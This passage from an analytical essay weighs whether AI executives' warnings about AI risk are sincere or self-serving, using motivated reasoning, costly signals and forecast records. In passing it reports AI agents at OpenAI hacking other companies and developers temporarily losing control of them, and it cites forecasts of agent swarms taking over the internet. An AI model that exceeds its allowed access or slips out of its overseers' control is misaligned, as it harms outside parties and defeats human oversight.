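OpenAI also asked for regulation in public while resisting it in private, as it did in 2022 and 2023 over Europe's AI Act. The New Republic's writer, a climate reporter, compares this to the oil companies that backed a global climate agreement in 2015 and kept lobbying against climate laws. One important difference, she concedes, is that oil companies spent decades playing down the danger, while AI executives have been among the loudest in announcing it. Altman could also have thought GPT-3 harmless and its successors dangerous, in which case it would be consistent to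 want light rules for GPT-3 and licences for later models.

Altman's turn against licensing in 2025 is much harder to defend on those grounds. Models had become far more capable since he proposed it in 2023, so the case for it had if anything grown stronger, but the government had changed and now disliked regulation. This reversal is therefore the best evidence that political convenience shaped what he said. His shift back towards caution in 2026 is consistent with a response to events, since it followed a serious accident at his own company and the president was still the same.

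### Amodei's reply

Amodei answered the marketing charge in a long post on X in August 2026. He was responding to criticism on the *All-In* podcast, where the investor Gavin Baker had accused him of turning the public against AI and David Sacks had said he was using fear to win rules only Anthropic could easily meet. Baker also claimed to have heard from several people that Amodei thought Anthropic might one day be the world's only private company. Kahn reported that a spokeswoman called this "complete and utter nonsense", but that Amodei did not address it himself, as Sacks pointed out.

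Amodei wrote that his essays cover AI's benefits as much as its risks, but that people clip the gloomy parts for social media. He argued that the public's hostility came from a "crisis of trust" that no advertising campaign could fix. "The thing that will work is actually curing cancer," he wrote. He said the most accurate criticism of AI companies, including his own, was that they had not yet delivered on their big promises. Until they did, he would avoid empty promises and be honest about the risks.

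His example was well chosen. When Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans, 48% put curing diseases among their top three hopes for AI, more than chose anything else. But the reply deals mainly with Baker's complaint that the warnings are bad for business, and less with the suspicion that they are good for it. Amodei wrote that honesty about risk may earn a company more trust than ignoring it. He in effect accepts one version of the self-interest reading, that the warnings benefit his company, while denying that he says anything he does not believe, and these positions are compatible.

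### Motivated belief

A belief can be both sincere and self-serving. Psychologists use the term "motivated reasoning" for accepting welcome evidence easily and looking for flaws in unwelcome evidence, which people usually do without noticing.

In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues gave pairs of students the papers from a lawsuit over a road accident. They made one student the plaintiff and the other the defendant, and paid a bonus to anyone who came close to guessing what a judge would award. The plaintiffs' guesses were on average about $18,500 higher than the defendants'. When students learned their roles only after reading the papers, the gap shrank to about $7,000.

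Views that people formed before they had a stake therefore deserve more weight. These include the views of Good, Bostrom and many of the researchers surveyed in 2022. Someone who received shares in Anthropic and then became convinced that superintelligence was imminent may be just as sincere but less reliable.

In September 2017, OpenAI co-founders Sutskever and Brockman wrote to Musk and Altman that they had let "the idea of financial return 2-3 years down the line" drive their decisions. They had not objected to a plan that could have given Musk control of AGI, because they thought their shares were good enough. Self-interest led them to avoid thinking about an awkward question, without their having to lie to themselves. In the same email, they asked Altman whether AGI was truly his main motivation. Outsiders reading his speeches are unlikely to be able to tell if his own co-founders could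 not.

The belief that most deserves this suspicion is that AI is dangerous and so the speaker's own company should be the one to build it. The belief that AI is dangerous deserves less, because it is unpleasant for a person who builds AI. OpenAI's founders started it because they did not trust Google. Amodei and his colleagues left OpenAI to start Anthropic, Sutskever left to start Safe Superintelligence, and Musk started xAI. Coxon described Anthropic's staff as racing because they believed no rival would behave as responsibly. At most one of these companies can be the most responsible, so most people who believe this about their own employer are wrong.

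### Costly signals

Actions can reveal what people believe when words can't, provided that someone who was pretending would not benefit from them. Economists call such actions costly signals, following Michael Spence's 1973 work on job applicants. Brockman's journal contains a simple version of this test. He wrote that Musk was not going to risk his own money or give up on Mars, but if Musk really thought AGI would come first and change everything, "then why not?" The question was a little unfair, since Musk had supplied most of OpenAI's cash.

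Suppose that a sincere executive would make some sacrifice 30% of the time and a pretender only 3% of the time. An observer who was initially 50% confident that the executive was sincere should become about 91% confident after seeing the sacrifice, but should drop only to about 42% after not seeing it. The absence of a sacrifice is weak evidence of pretence because most sincere people don't make dramatic sacrifices either. A sacrifice is also evidence only that the executive believes the claim, not that the claim is true.

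| Action | Cost | Other reasons for it | Strength as a signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic holds back an early Claude, 2022 | The chance to release a chatbot before ChatGPT | Nobody yet knew how popular chatbots would be | Fairly strong |
| OpenAI pauses parts of its training, 2026 | Two weeks, and longer for some large runs | Its agents had just hacked other companies | Moderate at best |
| Anthropic admits outside evaluators, 2026 | Possible bad publicity | Earns trust, and Anthropic can end it | Moderate, until they publish something damaging |
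| Anthropic funds candidates who favour regulation, 2026 | $40 million | The rules might burden rivals more | Weak |
| Anthropic describes existential risk in its prospectus, 2026 | Perhaps a lower share price | Protection against lawsuits | Weak |
| Executives call for a joint slowdown, 2026 | Little unless others agree | Might preserve the leader's advantage | Weak |

Time magazine reported in 2024 that Anthropic had finished an early version of Claude months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, but chose to keep testing it. The decision gave away a head start that turned out to be extremely valuable. Anthropic could not have known how valuable, so it gave up more than it realized. Amodei has also offered his departure from OpenAI and Anthropic's early spending on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, as proof of commitment. Leaving was a risk at the time, but it has since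 made the founders very rich.

The prospectus is weaker evidence of sincere belief than it looks. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that it gives 93 of its 335 pages to risk factors, while SpaceX's gave 38 of more than 250. But shareholders sue over dangers that a company left out, and hardly ever over dangers that it exaggerated, so a careful lawyer would list extinction whether or not the chief executive believed in it. This weakens the argument by The State of AI, a website, that talk of existential risk had few consequences for Anthropic until it had to make the warning under legal liability.

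Coxon's resignation is a stronger signal than anything in the table, but it shows what he believes rather than what the company does. No frontier developer has done the equivalent, which would be to stop training its best model for many months while its rivals carried on.

### How the forecasts turned out

Checking dated forecasts is a more direct test than studying motives. The forecast about code in the table below comes from Amodei's March 2025 appearance at the Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. Sutskever made his predictions in a private email in July 2017.

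| Forecast | Due by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sutskever: convincing chatbots | 2020 | ChatGPT, late 2022 |
| Sutskever: AI consistently wins programming competitions | 2020 | OpenAI's models solved every problem at the 2025 student world finals |
| Sutskever: AI proves a long-standing conjecture | 2020 | Several famous ones in autumn 2026 |
| Sutskever: robotics "completely solved" | 2020 | Not yet |
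| Amodei: AI writes 90% of code | September 2025 | More than 80% at Anthropic itself by June 2026 |
| Aschenbrenner: AGI is strikingly plausible | 2027 | Not yet due, and depends on the definition |
| Amodei: a swarm of agents could take over much of the internet | March to September 2027 | Not yet due |

The forecasters were mostly right about what AI would learn to do, but their dates were one to six years too early. If they were acting out of self-interest, we would expect early dates, because these help to raise money. Sutskever gave his dates in a private email, but that does not settle whether they were sincere, because he was writing to OpenAI's main donor and went on to say that the work would need large amounts of capital. But he also thought AGI would need less than $10 billion of hardware, far less than the industry later spent, and someone inflating a request would be unlikely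 to have chosen such a low figure.

By late 2026, the evidence about capabilities no longer depended on trusting the companies. In November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). In software, METR (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models succeeded about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours, compared with about one hour in March 2025.

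Warnings about hacking have a mixed record. In 2019 OpenAI held back its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse, then released it in full nine months later after seeing no strong evidence of misuse. Recent warnings have held up better. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that both models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The test had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models some extra access.

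Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* defines "powerful AI" as AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields and can prove unsolved theorems, write extremely good novels and write difficult codebases from scratch. According to Semafor, Amodei thought in January 2026 that it could be two years away. By the end of that year, AI had clearly met the standard for theorems and come close to meeting the one for code, but there was no agreed test for the novels.

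The claims that matter most for policy remain untested. AI speeds up AI research, but nobody has shown that it can improve itself without people. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one, and they achieved 15% and 2% of its gain. No country has gained a decisive strategic advantage from an AI lead. OpenAI's July breach showed that developers can temporarily lose control of agents. This is some evidence for the fear that AI could cause human extinction, but extinction would require far more than a temporary loss of control. Accurate forecasts about theorems are also weak evidence that the same people are right about extinction.

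### Critics with interests of their own

The people who accuse AI companies of self-interest often have financial interests of their own. Sacks and Baker are investors, and strict rules on frontier models could hurt companies in which such investors hold shares. Sacks would probably call Amodei's proposals regulatory capture whether or not Amodei was sincere, so the accusation should persuade a listener about as little as an executive's prediction of superintelligence. His argument and Baker's also depend on different facts. Baker says the warnings hurt AI companies by turning the public against data centres, while Sacks says they help Anthropic. Both could be right if the warnings hurt the industry as a whole but give Anthropic an advantage within it.

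Huang's opposition to a slowdown is to be expected, given Nvidia's interests. Rivals are no more neutral. OpenAI says that Musk sued it to help xAI, and his lawyers picked the most embarrassing lines in Brockman's journal. Musk agreed with Amodei in September, apparently against his interest as a competitor, but he was also Anthropic's supplier. Global Times reported that Anthropic was paying his company SpaceX about $1.25 billion a month for computing power. A slowdown might cost him some of that money, so his support may still have been sincere.

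Chinese state media have an obvious stake. The Global Times article, published six days after Amodei's essay, quotes Chinese analysts who call the slowdown an attempt to turn a temporary lead into lasting barriers. It then praises China's open models, which it says account for 41% of downloads on the platform Hugging Face. A Communist Party newspaper would probably have printed much the same thing whether or not Amodei was sincere. The November essay in the party's journal *Qiushi* is more informative because it agreed with part of what the American executives had said about the danger.

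Rejecting a criticism because of who makes it is also a genetic fallacy. Global Times would like its readers to use Chinese models, but it took its figures on Anthropic's computing contracts from other news reports, which anyone can look up. If the figures are right, the newspaper has a fair point that Anthropic was buying enormous amounts of computing power while asking the industry to slow down.
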